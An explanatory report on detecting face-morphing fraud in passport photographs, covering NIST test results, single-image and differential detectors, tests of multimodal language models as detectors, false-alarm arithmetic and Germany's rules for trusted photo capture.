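*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from NIST's continuing test of morph detectors. The test included crude morphs from tools that anyone could use, morphs from automated research methods, and careful ones made with commercial-grade software. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs, even among the crude ones. They missed far fewer at a false alarm rate of 10%, but an office using that setting would have to investigate one honest applicant in ten.

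The one exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one collection at the same 1% false alarm rate. The university had developed the technique used to make those morphs. Ngan and colleagues concluded that developers can train a detector to recognise a particular morphing process, and that testers should therefore use different collections for training and testing.

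The same gap remained five years later. In August 2025, NIST announced that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs, at a 1% false alarm rate, if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, the share caught could fall "well below 40%". These figures don't show whether detectors have improved a lot or a little since 2020.

NIST keeps its test images secret so that developers can't train on them, and adds new kinds of morph as they appear. By May 2026 it had added two diffusion methods, and Ngan still considered unfamiliar morphs one of the main problems for single-image detection, according to Biometric Update.

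NIST's public ranking, updated on 9 January 2026, lists each detector's miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, a stricter standard than the 1% used in the 2020 report. It gives separate results for different collections of morphs. An office needs these separate results because it can't control which software a fraudster uses, and a detector with a good average can still miss nearly every morph of one kind.

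Developers can retrain a detector whenever a new morphing method appears, and Raja recommends including diffusion morphs in the training data, according to Biometric Update. But they can only do this after learning of the method, and morphs that reach an office before then may get through. Networks that learn from new examples also tend to lose what they learned from old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Guido Borghi of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia told the workshop about a possible solution that also respects privacy. Several organisations train a shared model, and each deletes its new photographs before passing on the updated version.

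A detector can make many more errors on photographs from a new collection, even when it was trained on the same types of morph. In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (2026), Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of a large general-purpose image network, using faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The average of its miss rate and false alarm rate was 0.0% and 0.1% on two other collections, but 31.1% on a third, FERET, which contains portraits from the 1990s. The FERET morphs were of the landmark and StyleGAN types, which the training data also included.

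### Retouching, printing and scanning

Ngan and Grother show a morph before and after retouching, and note that retouching can remove some or all of the visible faults.

Reducing a morph's visible faults hinders some detectors more than others. In Ivanovska and Štruc's comparison, MADation, an adapted general-purpose image model, had an equal error rate of 1.5% on two collections of ordinary landmark morphs, but 28% on a collection with the visible faults reduced. PW-MAD, a detector trained to judge small areas of the picture as well as the whole, had a rate of 4.4% on the improved morphs. This difference would be expected if MADation had learned mainly the obvious faults and PW-MAD had learned fainter traces.

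In many countries, applicants mail in a printed photograph, which the office scans. Printing softens fine detail and scanning adds noise, so the traces of morphing become fainter. Genuine photographs also acquire irregularities that a detector may mistake for those traces.

Ngan and colleagues tested detectors on pictures that had been printed and then scanned at 300 pixels per inch. Most detectors missed few of the scanned morphs, but only because they flagged most scanned photographs, including genuine ones. The Bologna detector instead missed morphs that it had caught as digital files. Printing and scanning raised its miss rate on these morphs by 49%, probably meaning percentage points.

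An office knows which photographs it has scanned itself, so it could use a different detector or threshold for them. BioLab's *Single-image Morph Attack Detection*, a public test run by the University of Bologna, allows for this by giving each detector a label that marks the picture as digital, scanned or of unknown origin. Two of the test's collections contain the same 100 retouched morphs and 130 genuine photographs, one as digital files and the other as scans of professional prints, so any difference in a detector's results comes from the printing and scanning. Developers must wait 15 days between submissions to the same collection, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test by trial and error.

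Partners in the EU-funded iMARS project had submitted 34 single-image detectors to the Bologna tests by late 2024. The project aimed for a false alarm rate below 8% with no more than 10% of morphs missed, and it met this target on every single-image collection, according to Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging*. These results are far better than those of 2020, but the false alarm rate is too high for most offices. The project created some of the test collections, so its partners may have known more about the morphs than an outside developer would.

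### Honest photographs are processed too

A detector can't treat every sign of editing as evidence of a morph. Many phones combine several exposures into one photograph, and averaging two exposures reduces random noise to 0.71 of its original level, just as blending two portraits equally does. Beauty filters smooth the skin, and photographers sharpen, crop and resize their pictures. A detector trained only on unedited portraits may flag all of these pictures as morphs.

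Resolution also affects detection. Ngan and colleagues found that some detectors made fewer errors on larger pictures, with little further benefit once the eyes were more than 600 pixels apart. But at a fixed threshold, larger pictures produced fewer false alarms and more missed morphs. An office that set its threshold using large, sharp portraits would therefore wrongly flag more of the applicants who sent smaller ones.

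Marriott studied compression using about 23,000 images from three collections of identity-document photographs and one of police portraits. The faces measured 216 by 216 pixels, and a colour picture of that size takes up about 140 kilobytes uncompressed. He compressed the pictures in five file formats, down to 1.1 kilobytes, which is small enough for a printed QR code.

Light compression didn't increase the miss rate. Heavy compression hid some traces but also created new faults, so the share of morphs caught rose or fell depending on the format. Heavy compression also led to more false alarms. Marriott concluded that an attacker can't rely on compression to avoid detection, and that authorities can safely compress pictures of this size to about 20 kilobytes. At 1.1 kilobytes a person may still recognise the face, but detection is no longer reliable, so he recommends using QR codes only for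 photographs captured securely.

Changing the threshold according to file size did very little to correct for heavy compression. Retraining a detector from the company Idemia on heavily compressed pictures helped more, but its results remained far below those on uncompressed pictures.

### Training on simulated traces

Ivanovska's team developed SelfMAD to make detectors less dependent on particular morphing methods. According to Biometric Update, the team trains it on images that contain the kinds of traces morphs leave, without making any morphs. This is possible because most traces don't depend on a second face. For example, blending a photograph with a slightly shifted copy of itself produces doubled edges. A network that has to separate such pictures from untouched ones can't succeed by learning the traces specific to one morphing program.

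Every real morph is therefore a type of image that SelfMAD was not trained on. The table gives equal error rates from Ivanovska and Štruc's comparison for SelfMAD and two detectors trained on real morphs, PW-MAD and AAW-MAD. AAW-MAD analyses the picture at several levels of detail.

| Kind of morph | PW-MAD | AAW-MAD | SelfMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark, three ordinary collections | 2–10% | 2–12% | 0–3% |
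| Landmark, visible faults reduced | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| StyleGAN | 17% | 44% | 10% |
| MIPGAN | 4% | 23% | 3% |
| MorDIFF | 11% | 13% | 1% |
| Diffusion guided by a recogniser | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Diffusion, a 2024 method | 42% | 1% | 8% |
| Average of all nine collections | 13% | 14% | 4% |

The detectors trained on morphs failed in ways an office couldn't have predicted from their results on landmark morphs. AAW-MAD was almost perfect on the 2024 diffusion method but close to guessing on StyleGAN morphs, which are older and often less convincing. PW-MAD had the opposite pattern. SelfMAD's worst result was 10%, so training on simulated traces does seem to help with unfamiliar morphs.

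Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also tested SelfMAD and got less impressive results. They set each detector's threshold on one collection of photographs, then measured the average of its miss rate and false alarm rate on that collection and on others.

| Detector | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| OrthoMAD | 9.3% | 34.8% |
| IDistill | 3.3% | 26.4% |
| MADation, smaller version | 0.4% | 15.5% |
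| MADation, larger version | 0.2% | 19.2% |
| SelfMAD | 6.5% | 12.9% |

SelfMAD still had the lowest error on other collections, but that error, 12.9%, was more than three times its average in the first comparison. The two comparisons used different pictures and chose the threshold differently. To calculate an equal error rate, a tester looks at the results and then picks the threshold that balances the two kinds of error. An office can't do that, so the higher figure is closer to what it might experience.

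### Asking a general-purpose model

Multimodal language models can answer questions about pictures and are trained on a huge variety of images. Ivanovska and Štruc tested whether 19 freely available models could recognise morphs without special training. They showed each model one face at a time and asked whether it was a morphing attack, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

They used the model's internal scores for the two words, *z*₁ for "yes" and *z*₂ for "no", to calculate the probability of a morph:

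exp(*z*₁) / [ exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) ]

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. A tester can apply a threshold to this number, but not to a plain yes or no.

The best model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, had an average equal error rate of 2.75%, compared with 3.58% for SelfMAD. The LLaVA model made no errors on the three collections of ordinary landmark morphs, but its error rates were 8.3% on MorDIFF and 7.4% on the 2024 diffusion method. The average for all 19 models was 19.5%. Larger models weren't consistently better, and for certain kinds of morph, some models systematically scored genuine photographs as more likely to be morphs than the morphs themselves, with error rates as high as 92%.

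LLaVA's lead over specialised detectors is less secure than these averages suggest. Ivanovska and Štruc picked the best of 19 models using the same pictures they used to report its score, so luck may have contributed. They also say that LLaVA's error rate was about half that of UBO-R3, a leading detector trained on many kinds of morph. But they excluded UBO-R3 from the five collections on which LLaVA did best overall, because it had been trained on morphs from them. On the four collections that all three detectors share, the average error rates are 5.4% for UBO-R3, 4.6% for LLaVA and 4.4% for SelfMAD.

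Some of the other published figures are inconsistent. For MorDIFF, LLaVA's equal error rate is given as 8.3%, meaning that it misses 8.3% of morphs when its false alarm rate is also 8.3%. Reducing misses to 5% cannot lower the false alarm rate, yet the rate given for that setting is 5.4%.

In August 2026, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues reported a much worse result for the same model, which they called LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. They prompted 16 models to write a score between 0 and 1 for each picture. LLaVA's average error was 31.9%, the best model's was 19.4%, and several models did no better than guessing.

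The two tests used different pictures, thresholds and ways of reading the answer, and the last difference explains part of the gap. When Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of a written score, the error of InternVL3-8B fell from 19.4% to 13.1%, and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 41.9% to 18.9%. They didn't report the same comparison for LLaVA. A detector isn't ready for use in a passport office if its error rate can double depending on how its answer is read.

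Ivanovska and Štruc also tried adding to the question a description of typical faults or a list of facial areas to examine. This generally made the small and medium-sized models worse at detecting morphs and most of the large ones better.

LLaVA can also describe suspicious features in a photograph, which might help an examiner. Its description of a morph made by a generator listed unusual symmetry, smooth skin and uniform hair. But an honest applicant can have a symmetrical face and smooth skin, and neither team measured how often such explanations were correct.

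Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues reduced InternVL3-8B's average error from 19.4% to 2.9% by training it on about 150,000 questions and answers about morphs, along with general descriptions of faces. SelfMAD's average error on the same test was 11.3%. Adapting only the part of a model that processes images gave 3.7% at best, but that part worked far faster than a full language model, which would matter at a busy gate.

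Those figures measure performance mainly on familiar kinds of morph, because the training and test morphs showed different people but were made with largely the same methods. NIST also found that detectors can do extremely well under those conditions. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues caution that their results don't show that detection works on unfamiliar methods, and they didn't test printed and scanned pictures.

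The evidence on unfamiliar morphs is therefore encouraging for SelfMAD and mixed for language models not trained to detect morphs. Both teams used open models with at most 34 billion parameters, so stronger commercial models might do better.

### One hundred morphs in a million applications

Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms if morphs are rare. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications a year and 100 of them contain morphs, though nobody knows the true number. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest applicants. Even if it also caught all 100 morphs, only about one in 101 of its 10,099 alarms would be correct.

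In general, if *p* is the share of applications with a morph, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [ *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f* ]

The table applies this to several false alarm rates, including the iMARS target of 8% and the 0.3% used in NIST's ranking. The last column assumes that the detector misses 60% of the morphs, which is roughly the lowest miss rate consistent with NIST's description of unfamiliar software at a 1% false alarm rate.

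| False alarm rate | Honest applicants flagged | Correct alarms, no morphs missed | Correct alarms, 60% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | About 80,000 | 1 in 801 | 1 in 2,001 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 251 |
| 0.3% | About 3,000 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 76 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 7 |

The table keeps the miss rate fixed within each column, but a real detector misses more morphs as its operator lowers the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate has to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct, which is a hundred times lower than the 1% at which researchers often compare detectors.

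Many tests are too small to measure such a low rate. BioLab's largest single-image collection contains 25,200 morphs but only 300 genuine photographs, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.33%. A detector that raised no false alarms on those 300 photographs could still have a true rate of nearly 1%. At a rate of 0.01%, finding ten false alarms would take about 100,000 genuine photographs.

A detector can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. In the example with no misses and a 1% false alarm rate, one in 101 flagged applications is a morph, compared with one in 10,000 of all applications. Spending ten minutes on each flagged application would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one official. Ngan and colleagues point out that a detector with no false alarms would be worthwhile even if it missed most morphs, because an office without a detector may catch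 none.

The official then has to decide which alarms are correct. Ngan and Grother suggest inspecting the photograph for visible faults and checking the information stored in the image file, such as the date, the camera and any editing software. This information is sometimes missing, and a careful fraudster can change it. Their other suggestions require earlier photographs of the applicant, a database to search or a new trusted photograph. If the applicant is applying for the first time and the office has no database, the only one of these the official can use is a new trusted photograph.

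## How much does a trusted second photograph help against morphs?

Differential detectors compare the submitted picture with a trusted photograph of the person present. An equal morph of two strangers resembles each of them less than a second photograph of that person normally would, and the detectors look for this difference. It is usually large at a border gate, where the person present is B. At enrolment the person present is A, and a morph that contains mostly A's face may look like an ordinary photograph of A.

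### Comparing two embeddings

The simplest differential detector is a face recogniser with a second, stricter threshold. In an earlier example, B's live photograph scored 0.9 against B's own reference and 0.64 against an equal morph. A gate with a threshold of 0.4 would accept both, but a detector that requires at least 0.75 would flag the morph.

A single score reduces every difference between two faces to one number. The detector in *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) keeps more information by subtracting one embedding from the other, entry by entry, which gives several hundred differences. A classifier trained on labelled pairs then judges whether these differences look more like those from honest pairs or from morphs. Only this small classifier needs training on morphs, because the recogniser that supplies the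 embeddings was already trained on a huge collection of ordinary faces.

### Taking the live face out, or putting more of it in

Demorphing tries to undo the blend. Let *M* be the brightness of a point in the submitted picture, *L* the brightness of the same point in the live picture, and *k* a guess at the live person's share of the morph. The method calculates

*R* = (*M* − *kL*) / (1 − *k*)

In the earlier example, a point on A's cheek had a brightness of 180, the same point on B's had 120, and the equal morph had 150. If B stands at the gate and *k* is 0.5, the formula gives (150 − 60) / 0.5 = 180, which is A's value. If the submitted picture is an unmorphed photograph of B, the formula gives 120, which is B's own value. A recogniser then compares the resulting face with the live one, and a poor match suggests that the submitted picture also contained somebody else's face.

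The formula also magnifies innocent differences. If B's honest photograph has a brightness of 130 at that point because of the lighting, the result is 140, so a difference of 10 becomes 20. In *SFDemorpher*, Ismayilov and Spreeuwers (2026) tested the original method with *k* at 0.3. At that setting the difference grows only to about 14, but more of B remains in the result when the photograph is a real morph. In *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues (2024) add that real morphs are rarely a simple weighted average, and that small errors in placing the landmarks can spoil the result.

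*Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) instead blends the submitted picture with the live face again. It scores both the submitted picture and the new blend against the live face, then subtracts the picture's score from the blend's. A genuine photograph should change little, because it already shows the same person, while a morph should move noticeably closer to the live face.

Simple geometry suggests a limit to this idea. If the new blend lands exactly halfway, a morph 45 degrees from the live face moves to 22.5 degrees and its score rises by 0.22, from 0.71 to 0.92. A genuine photograph 25 degrees away gains only 0.07, but an old genuine photograph 60 degrees away gains 0.37, more than the morph. The gain grows steadily with the original angle, so ranking pairs by gain would be equivalent to ranking them by the plain score. Any advantage has to come from blends that don't land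 exactly halfway.

The measured advantage is modest. On the FEI Morph collection, with B as the live person, the plain score had an equal error rate of 1.7%, and blending again with the diffusion method MorDIFF reduced it to 1.1%. Blending with StyleGAN instead raised it to 4.5%, probably because that generator loses some of the person's identity when it redraws the face.

### Why identity carries over to new morphs

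In NIST's tests, differential detectors perform more consistently than single-image detectors across morphing methods, including methods that NIST keeps secret. Ngan and Grother attribute this to the differential detectors' use of face recognition, which compares identities instead of looking for particular faults or noise patterns.

A trusted second photograph should help because of the geometry of embeddings. Someone making a morph can retouch a ghosted hairline without affecting whom the picture matches. But moving the picture's embedding closer to A's generally moves it further from B's, whatever software produced the picture. Making the morph harder to detect by comparison with one person therefore makes it less useful to the other.

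Ismayilov and Spreeuwers tested six kinds of morph with B as the live person. AdaFace, an ordinary recogniser that compares only identity and had no training on morphs, had an equal error rate of 0.08%, while two detectors trained on morphs had rates of 7.8% and 10.3%. The test was easy in one respect, because each honest pair was a neutral and a smiling photograph of the same person.

Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2026) argue in *Find the Differences* that face recognition and differential detection are in principle very similar tasks. They say recognisers are vulnerable to morphs because operators choose match thresholds that suit ordinary photographs.

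A trusted second photograph doesn't guarantee that a detector will use identity well. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* describes a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, received both photographs and a written instruction. With an instruction that covered facial geometry, identity and blending faults, the model missed 70% of 120 morphs. With the best of 50 automatically generated instructions, which emphasised blending faults and skin texture, it missed 19%, catching all 80 morphs made by generators but missing 23 of the 40 landmark morphs. Neither instruction caused any false alarms on the 40 honest pairs. The researchers didn't repeat the test without the trusted photograph, so the model may have relied mostly on traces in the submitted one.

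Gonzalez-Soler, Dörsch and colleagues (2026), in *DifFoundMAD*, also use a general-purpose model, but they lightly retrain it and classify the difference between its embeddings of the two photographs. They report cutting the error rate at a strict security setting from 6.16% to 2.17%. Results on morphs from newer generators were uneven. For morphs from LADIMO, a diffusion method, the equal error rate was 0% with one collection of portraits and 21.9% with another. General image embeddings contain more than identity, so such a detector may be more sensitive to photographic style than one based on a face recogniser. The abstract gives one overall result, without separate figures for A and B.

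### B at the border, A at enrolment

In the earlier example, the morph with 30% of B scored 0.39 against B's photograph and 0.92 against A's. A detector at the border would flag 0.39 as suspiciously low, if the recogniser accepted the pair at all. At enrolment, the detector would be using the score of 0.92, which gives little reason to flag the morph.

Most tests cover only border checks. According to Di Domenico and colleagues, public test platforms generally leave out comparisons with A when the morph is weighted towards A. They built FEI Morph partly to fill this gap. Its first version contains 6,000 morphs of 200 people, made by three methods with weights of 0.3 and 0.5.

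These papers use opposite labels for the same tests. Di Domenico et al. and Jin et al. name each test after the person in front of the camera, so "accomplice" means the live face is A's. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers name each test after the person they are trying to recover, so their "criminal restoration" is the enrolment test, with A's live face, and their "accomplice restoration" is the border test, with B's.

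The table gives results on the first version of FEI Morph. The last two columns show the false alarm rate when the detector misses no more than 1% of morphs.

| Method | Equal error rate, live face A | Equal error rate, live face B | False alarms, live face A | False alarms, live face B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in skin texture | 20.0% | 18.5% | 62% | 70% |
| Original demorphing | 16.0% | 2.7% | 62% | 5% |
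| Difference in ArcFace embeddings | 17.8% | 6.8% | 77% | 30% |
| Difference in MagFace embeddings | 11.2% | 2.8% | 47% | 5% |
| ACIdA | 10.2% | 2.3% | 33% | 3% |
| Face Re-morphing with MorDIFF | 9.9% | 1.0% | 72% | 2% |

Every method that uses identity does much worse with A than with B. The texture method, which doesn't use identity, does about equally badly with both. Jin and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers and warn that the test conditions may have differed, so small differences between rows mean little.

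ACIdA is Di Domenico and colleagues' attempt to deal with the harder case. It first estimates the probability of three situations: the submitted picture is honest, it is a morph and the live person is A, or it is a morph and the live person is B. Call the second probability *q*. One module, with score *S*₁, combines identity with traces in the submitted picture. Another, with score *S*₂, uses identity alone. The final score is

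*q* *S*₁ + (1 − *q*) *S*₂

If *q* is 0.6, *S*₁ is 0.9 and *S*₂ is 0.3, the result is 0.66. The detector relies more on traces when the live person seems likely to be A, because identity is then a weaker clue.

Tests of ACIdA's parts give the most direct measure of what the second photograph adds. A network that used only the submitted picture had an equal error rate of 12.5%. The identity module, which compares that picture with the trusted photograph, had a rate of 2.8% when the trusted photograph showed B. When it showed A, the rate was 11.2%, only slightly better than with no second photograph.

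ACIdA correctly classifies a picture as honest or as one of the two kinds of morph only about two thirds of the time. Di Domenico and colleagues calculate that perfect classification would lower its overall equal error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, which they see as room for improvement. But 1.8% isn't a realistic target, because a system that could perfectly tell honest pictures from both kinds of morph would already have solved the detection problem.

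Relying on traces also has a drawback at the border. On the University of Bologna's public test, ACIdA had an equal error rate of 7.8%, compared with 4.5% for Scherhag and colleagues' simpler detector. BioLab's *Differential Morph Attack Detection* describes the test's images as high-resolution digital portraits, with 3,000 honest comparisons and 30,550 involving morphs, at weights of 0.3 and 0.5.

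Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the weighting accounts for part of the gap between A and B. On another collection, where every morph was an equal blend, their method made no errors with either person when it used landmark morphing for the second blend. The two collections also differ in their photographs and morphing methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

### Recovering the person who isn't there

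SFDemorpher replaces the demorphing formula with trained networks. It converts both pictures into the internal features that StyleGAN uses to draw a face, then combines them. From the combined features, the generator draws the person who is missing from the live picture, and AdaFace compares the drawn face with the live one.

Earlier trained demorphers learned only from morphs, so they also altered honest photographs as if removing a second person. On FEI Morph, the outputs of two of them for honest photographs scored only 0.65 and 0.68 against the originals. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers trained SFDemorpher alternately on morphs, where it had to recover A, and on honest photographs, which it had to leave unchanged. Its outputs for honest photographs scored 0.89. About 80% of its training data came from artificial people, which reduces the need for real portraits.

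The table compares SFDemorpher with two other detectors on the second version of FEI Morph, which uses more morphing methods than the first. The false alarm rates are again for detectors set to miss at most 1% of morphs.

| Method | Equal error rate, live face A | Equal error rate, live face B | False alarms, live face A | False alarms, live face B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace score alone | 11.88% | 0.20% | 45.25% | 0% |
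| ACIdA | 10.50% | 2.25% | 33.75% | 3.00% |
| SFDemorpher | 5.33% | 0.25% | 21.00% | 0% |

When B was the live person, AdaFace alone made almost no errors, so there was nothing for demorphing to improve. The test has only 400 honest pairs, so each is 0.25% of the total. When A was the live person, SFDemorpher halved the error, a substantial improvement over the older methods. But an office that wanted to miss no more than 1% of these morphs would still have to investigate about one honest applicant in five.

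The average similarity scores show why the enrolment case remains difficult. Two photographs of the same person scored about 0.88 in this collection, and the match threshold was 0.33. Each range covers the averages for six kinds of morph.

| Person in front of the camera | Morph against the live face | Recovered face against the live face | Recovered face against the missing person |
|---|---|---|---|
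| B | 0.37–0.45 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.71–0.79 |
| A | 0.64–0.74 | 0.38–0.48 | 0.44–0.54 |

At the border, the recogniser matches the recovered face to A and no longer to B. At enrolment, the recovered face is still a blend. On average it still matches A, and it matches B only slightly better than the morph did. These morphs kept A's hair and face outline and mixed only the inner face, so they contain no information for reconstructing the rest of B's head. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers excluded the enrolment case from training for this reason.

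They suggest that the recovered picture could help guards and passport officers understand an alarm. This is more convincing at the border than at enrolment, where an officer who treated the picture as a portrait of B could look for the wrong person.

The result also depends on the recogniser. Replacing AdaFace with ArcFace raised SFDemorpher's equal error rate at enrolment from 5.3% to 12.3%, which is worse than ACIdA's. Simulated printing and scanning raised SFDemorpher's rate only to 6.7%.

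### A detector at the gate

NIST's results are less encouraging than these research tests. The leading differential detector that Ngan described in May 2026 catches about 72% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate, according to Biometric Update. AdaFace alone did far better on FEI Morph with B's live face. The two results are not directly comparable, because NIST used different morphs and its single figure doesn't separate A from B. The difference is still a good reason not to expect error rates of a fraction of a percent at a real airport.

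Ngan suggested running such detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. This would avoid stopping honest travellers while the operator learned how many alarms were correct.

When a detector can stop travellers, its false alarms add to the recogniser's errors. If the recogniser wrongly rejects 2% of travellers and the detector wrongly flags 1%, the gate wrongly stops nearly 3%. Ngan and Grother suggest that an operator could compensate by making the recogniser slightly less strict. More morphs would then match the people using them, so the gate would depend more on its detector.

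They also say an officer can respond to an alarm by taking a new, high-quality picture of the traveller and comparing it with both the passport photograph and the original gate picture. If a blurred gate picture caused the alarm, the new one should score much better against the passport. If the score stays far below normal and the passport is only a year or two old, a morph becomes more likely.

The officer can also look for scars, moles and differences in the ears. In one of Ngan and Grother's examples, the live traveller has a bump on the right earlobe that is missing from the morph. Ears should be especially useful at the border, because many morphs keep A's ears and hair.

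### Honest people who look like morphs

Ageing, injury and poor image quality can lower an honest person's score as much as morphing does. If an old, unmorphed passport photograph scores 0.64 against its owner, a detector that uses only the score can't distinguish it from the equal morph in the first example.

The research collections test this problem only lightly. The honest pairs in FEI Morph differ in expression and lighting. A third collection that Ismayilov and Spreeuwers used also includes partly covered faces, and AdaFace's equal error rate there was 0.74%. Neither result shows how a detector would handle a passport near the end of its ten-year life.

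A detector can reduce the effect of a poor live picture by using several. *V-MAD* (2024) describes a detector that compares every frame of a video from the gate with the passport photograph. A separate tool rates the quality of each frame, and the system combines the two sets of scores, so a blink or a turn of the head in one frame may not harm the result. Video can't help with ageing, though, because every frame shows the same older face.

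Look-alikes cause the opposite error, because a morph that blends two similar people equally can score almost as high against each of them as a genuine photograph would. Di Domenico and colleagues tested four detectors, and all four made more errors as the two pictures in a pair became more similar. The detector that also checked for traces of morphing was affected least.

Ngan and Grother expect morphs of twins or same-sex siblings to be even harder to detect than morphs of unrelated people who look alike. Identical twins may not need a morph, since a recogniser that can't tell them apart will accept one twin with the other's genuine passport.

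### Searching the passport database

An office can also compare the submitted picture with everyone on file. Many passport offices already have software for this, so they may not need to buy a separate detector. Ngan and Grother describe what should appear at the top of the results. The last row of the table follows from the same reasoning.

| Application | Already on file | Honest photograph of A | Morph of A and B |
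|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | A only | A, with very high scores | A, with high but reduced scores |
| Renewal | A and B | A, with very high scores | A, B or both, with high but reduced scores |
| First application | B only | Nobody with a high score | B, with high but reduced scores |
| First application | Neither | Nobody with a high score | Nobody with a high score |

The second row shows why NIST finds renewals promising. According to Biometric Update, Ngan said early indications are that a search could flag morphs by finding high scores for more than one person. Ageing can lower the score against A's earlier photographs, but it doesn't normally make a picture resemble somebody else on file, so high scores for two people are stronger evidence of a morph than one reduced score.

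Two names can also have an innocent explanation, such as a twin on file or a chance resemblance to a stranger. As with target-identity images, the strict threshold that a large search needs may also exclude B from the results. The morph with 30% of B scored only 0.39 against the photograph of B used to make it, and would probably score lower against an older one. The search might then return only A, with scores close to those of an honest renewal.

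If only A is on file, the office must again judge whether A's score is lower than it should be. To do that, it needs to know what scores its recogniser normally gives for photographs of the same age and quality. Ngan and Grother stress that this calibration is essential and that the method's success depends heavily on the recogniser.

They suggest combining the search with three other checks: a direct comparison against all of A's earlier photographs, a differential detector and a single-image detector. If all four point to a morph, the office can ask A to appear in person. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the four rely on facial similarity, and ten years of ageing or a change in A's appearance could affect two or three of them together. The single-image detector is the most independent of the four, but also the least reliable on unfamiliar morphs.

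A renewal check also assumes that the earlier photograph was unmorphed. If A's first passport already contained a morph with B, a new morph of the same two people could match it very well. An unmorphed new photograph of A would then score unusually low.

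## Does taking the photograph at the office stop both attacks?

Taking the photograph at the office stops both attacks in their usual form. Both require someone to edit the image after the camera has recorded it, and A can't do that if the camera sends the picture straight to the office. Even a new morphing method that fools every detector wouldn't help A.

Trusted capture guarantees only that the photograph is an unaltered picture of whoever sat in front of the camera. If B goes to the office with A's papers, the office may store a genuine photograph of B under A's name. Someone still has to check that the person present is A.

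### What each kind of capture still trusts

Ngan and Grother trust attended capture more than unattended capture. Alternatives to attended capture can save people a long journey, but the authority has to accept more without checking it.

| Form of capture | What the authority controls | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attended, at the office | The camera, the room and the transmission | Its own staff |
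| Certified photographer with secure transmission | The transmission, and who may send pictures | The photographer, and the computer that holds the picture before it is sent |
| Unattended booth | The equipment and the transmission | The booth's ability to tell a live face from a picture or a disguise |
| Phone application | The software | A phone that belongs to A, and the application's defences |

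Unattended capture is open to two kinds of attack. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera something other than a live, bare face, such as a picture on a tablet. In an injection attack, someone feeds a file into the system in place of the camera's picture. Ngan and Grother want booths to detect presentation attacks and to cryptographically protect the pictures they take, so that nobody can alter them or upload others. They want phone applications to defend against both kinds of attack.

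An injection attack would let A submit a doctored file again, either a target-identity image or a morph. A presentation attack would probably work better with a morph, because the faint pattern in a target-identity image is less likely to survive being photographed from a screen.

### Germany's rules

People in Germany can no longer bring a printed photograph when they apply for a passport or identity card. The change took effect on 1 May 2025, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *From when am I no longer allowed to bring a paper passport*, and a transition period ended on 31 July 2025. The BSI, the federal information security agency, says the underlying act, published in December 2020, is meant in particular to prevent morphing. The change should work equally well against target-identity images, which the BSI's explanation doesn't mention.

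Applicants can have the photograph taken at the office, if it has the equipment, or by a photographer who sends it electronically. The detailed rules for photographers are in the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung* (2025), the interior ministry's draft changes to the passport ordinance. Photographers must register with a cloud service and prove both their trade and their identity, using an electronic ID of the highest security level. They must identify themselves again before every upload. The software encrypts the picture so the cloud service can't open it, and the applicant takes a printed code to the passport office, which uses it to fetch the picture.

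The service also attaches the sender's pseudonym to each picture, and the office enters the pseudonym in the passport register. If the office has grounds to suspect a picture, it can find out who sent it. The service keeps its transmission logs for ten and a half years, slightly longer than a ten-year passport is valid.

Encryption protects the picture only once the photographer's software has received it, so it can't show whether anyone altered the picture on the photographer's computer beforehand. The rules therefore make a dishonest photographer traceable but don't stop the fraud. The Federal Ministry of the Interior and for Community considered security checks on photographers but rejected them because it didn't want to place a whole trade under "blanket suspicion", according to its *Ordinance amending the Identity Card Ordinance, the Passport Ordinance, the Residence Ordinance* (2023).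 Ngan and Grother, by contrast, recommend that authorities train and vet the staff who take the pictures.

A photographer or shop can also use a certified camera terminal connected directly to the passport office's network, which leaves fewer opportunities to alter the picture than sending it from the photographer's own computer. The register records the business's name and the terminal's identifier.

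Photographers still supply a large share of the pictures. *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026), the German federal government's reply to questions from Green members of parliament, says that about 40% arrive through the cloud and about 32% come from PointID, the terminal that the federal printing company supplies to offices. If these figures cover the same pictures, the remaining 28% or so come from other manufacturers' equipment. About 4,950 of the 6,500 office sites have PointID.

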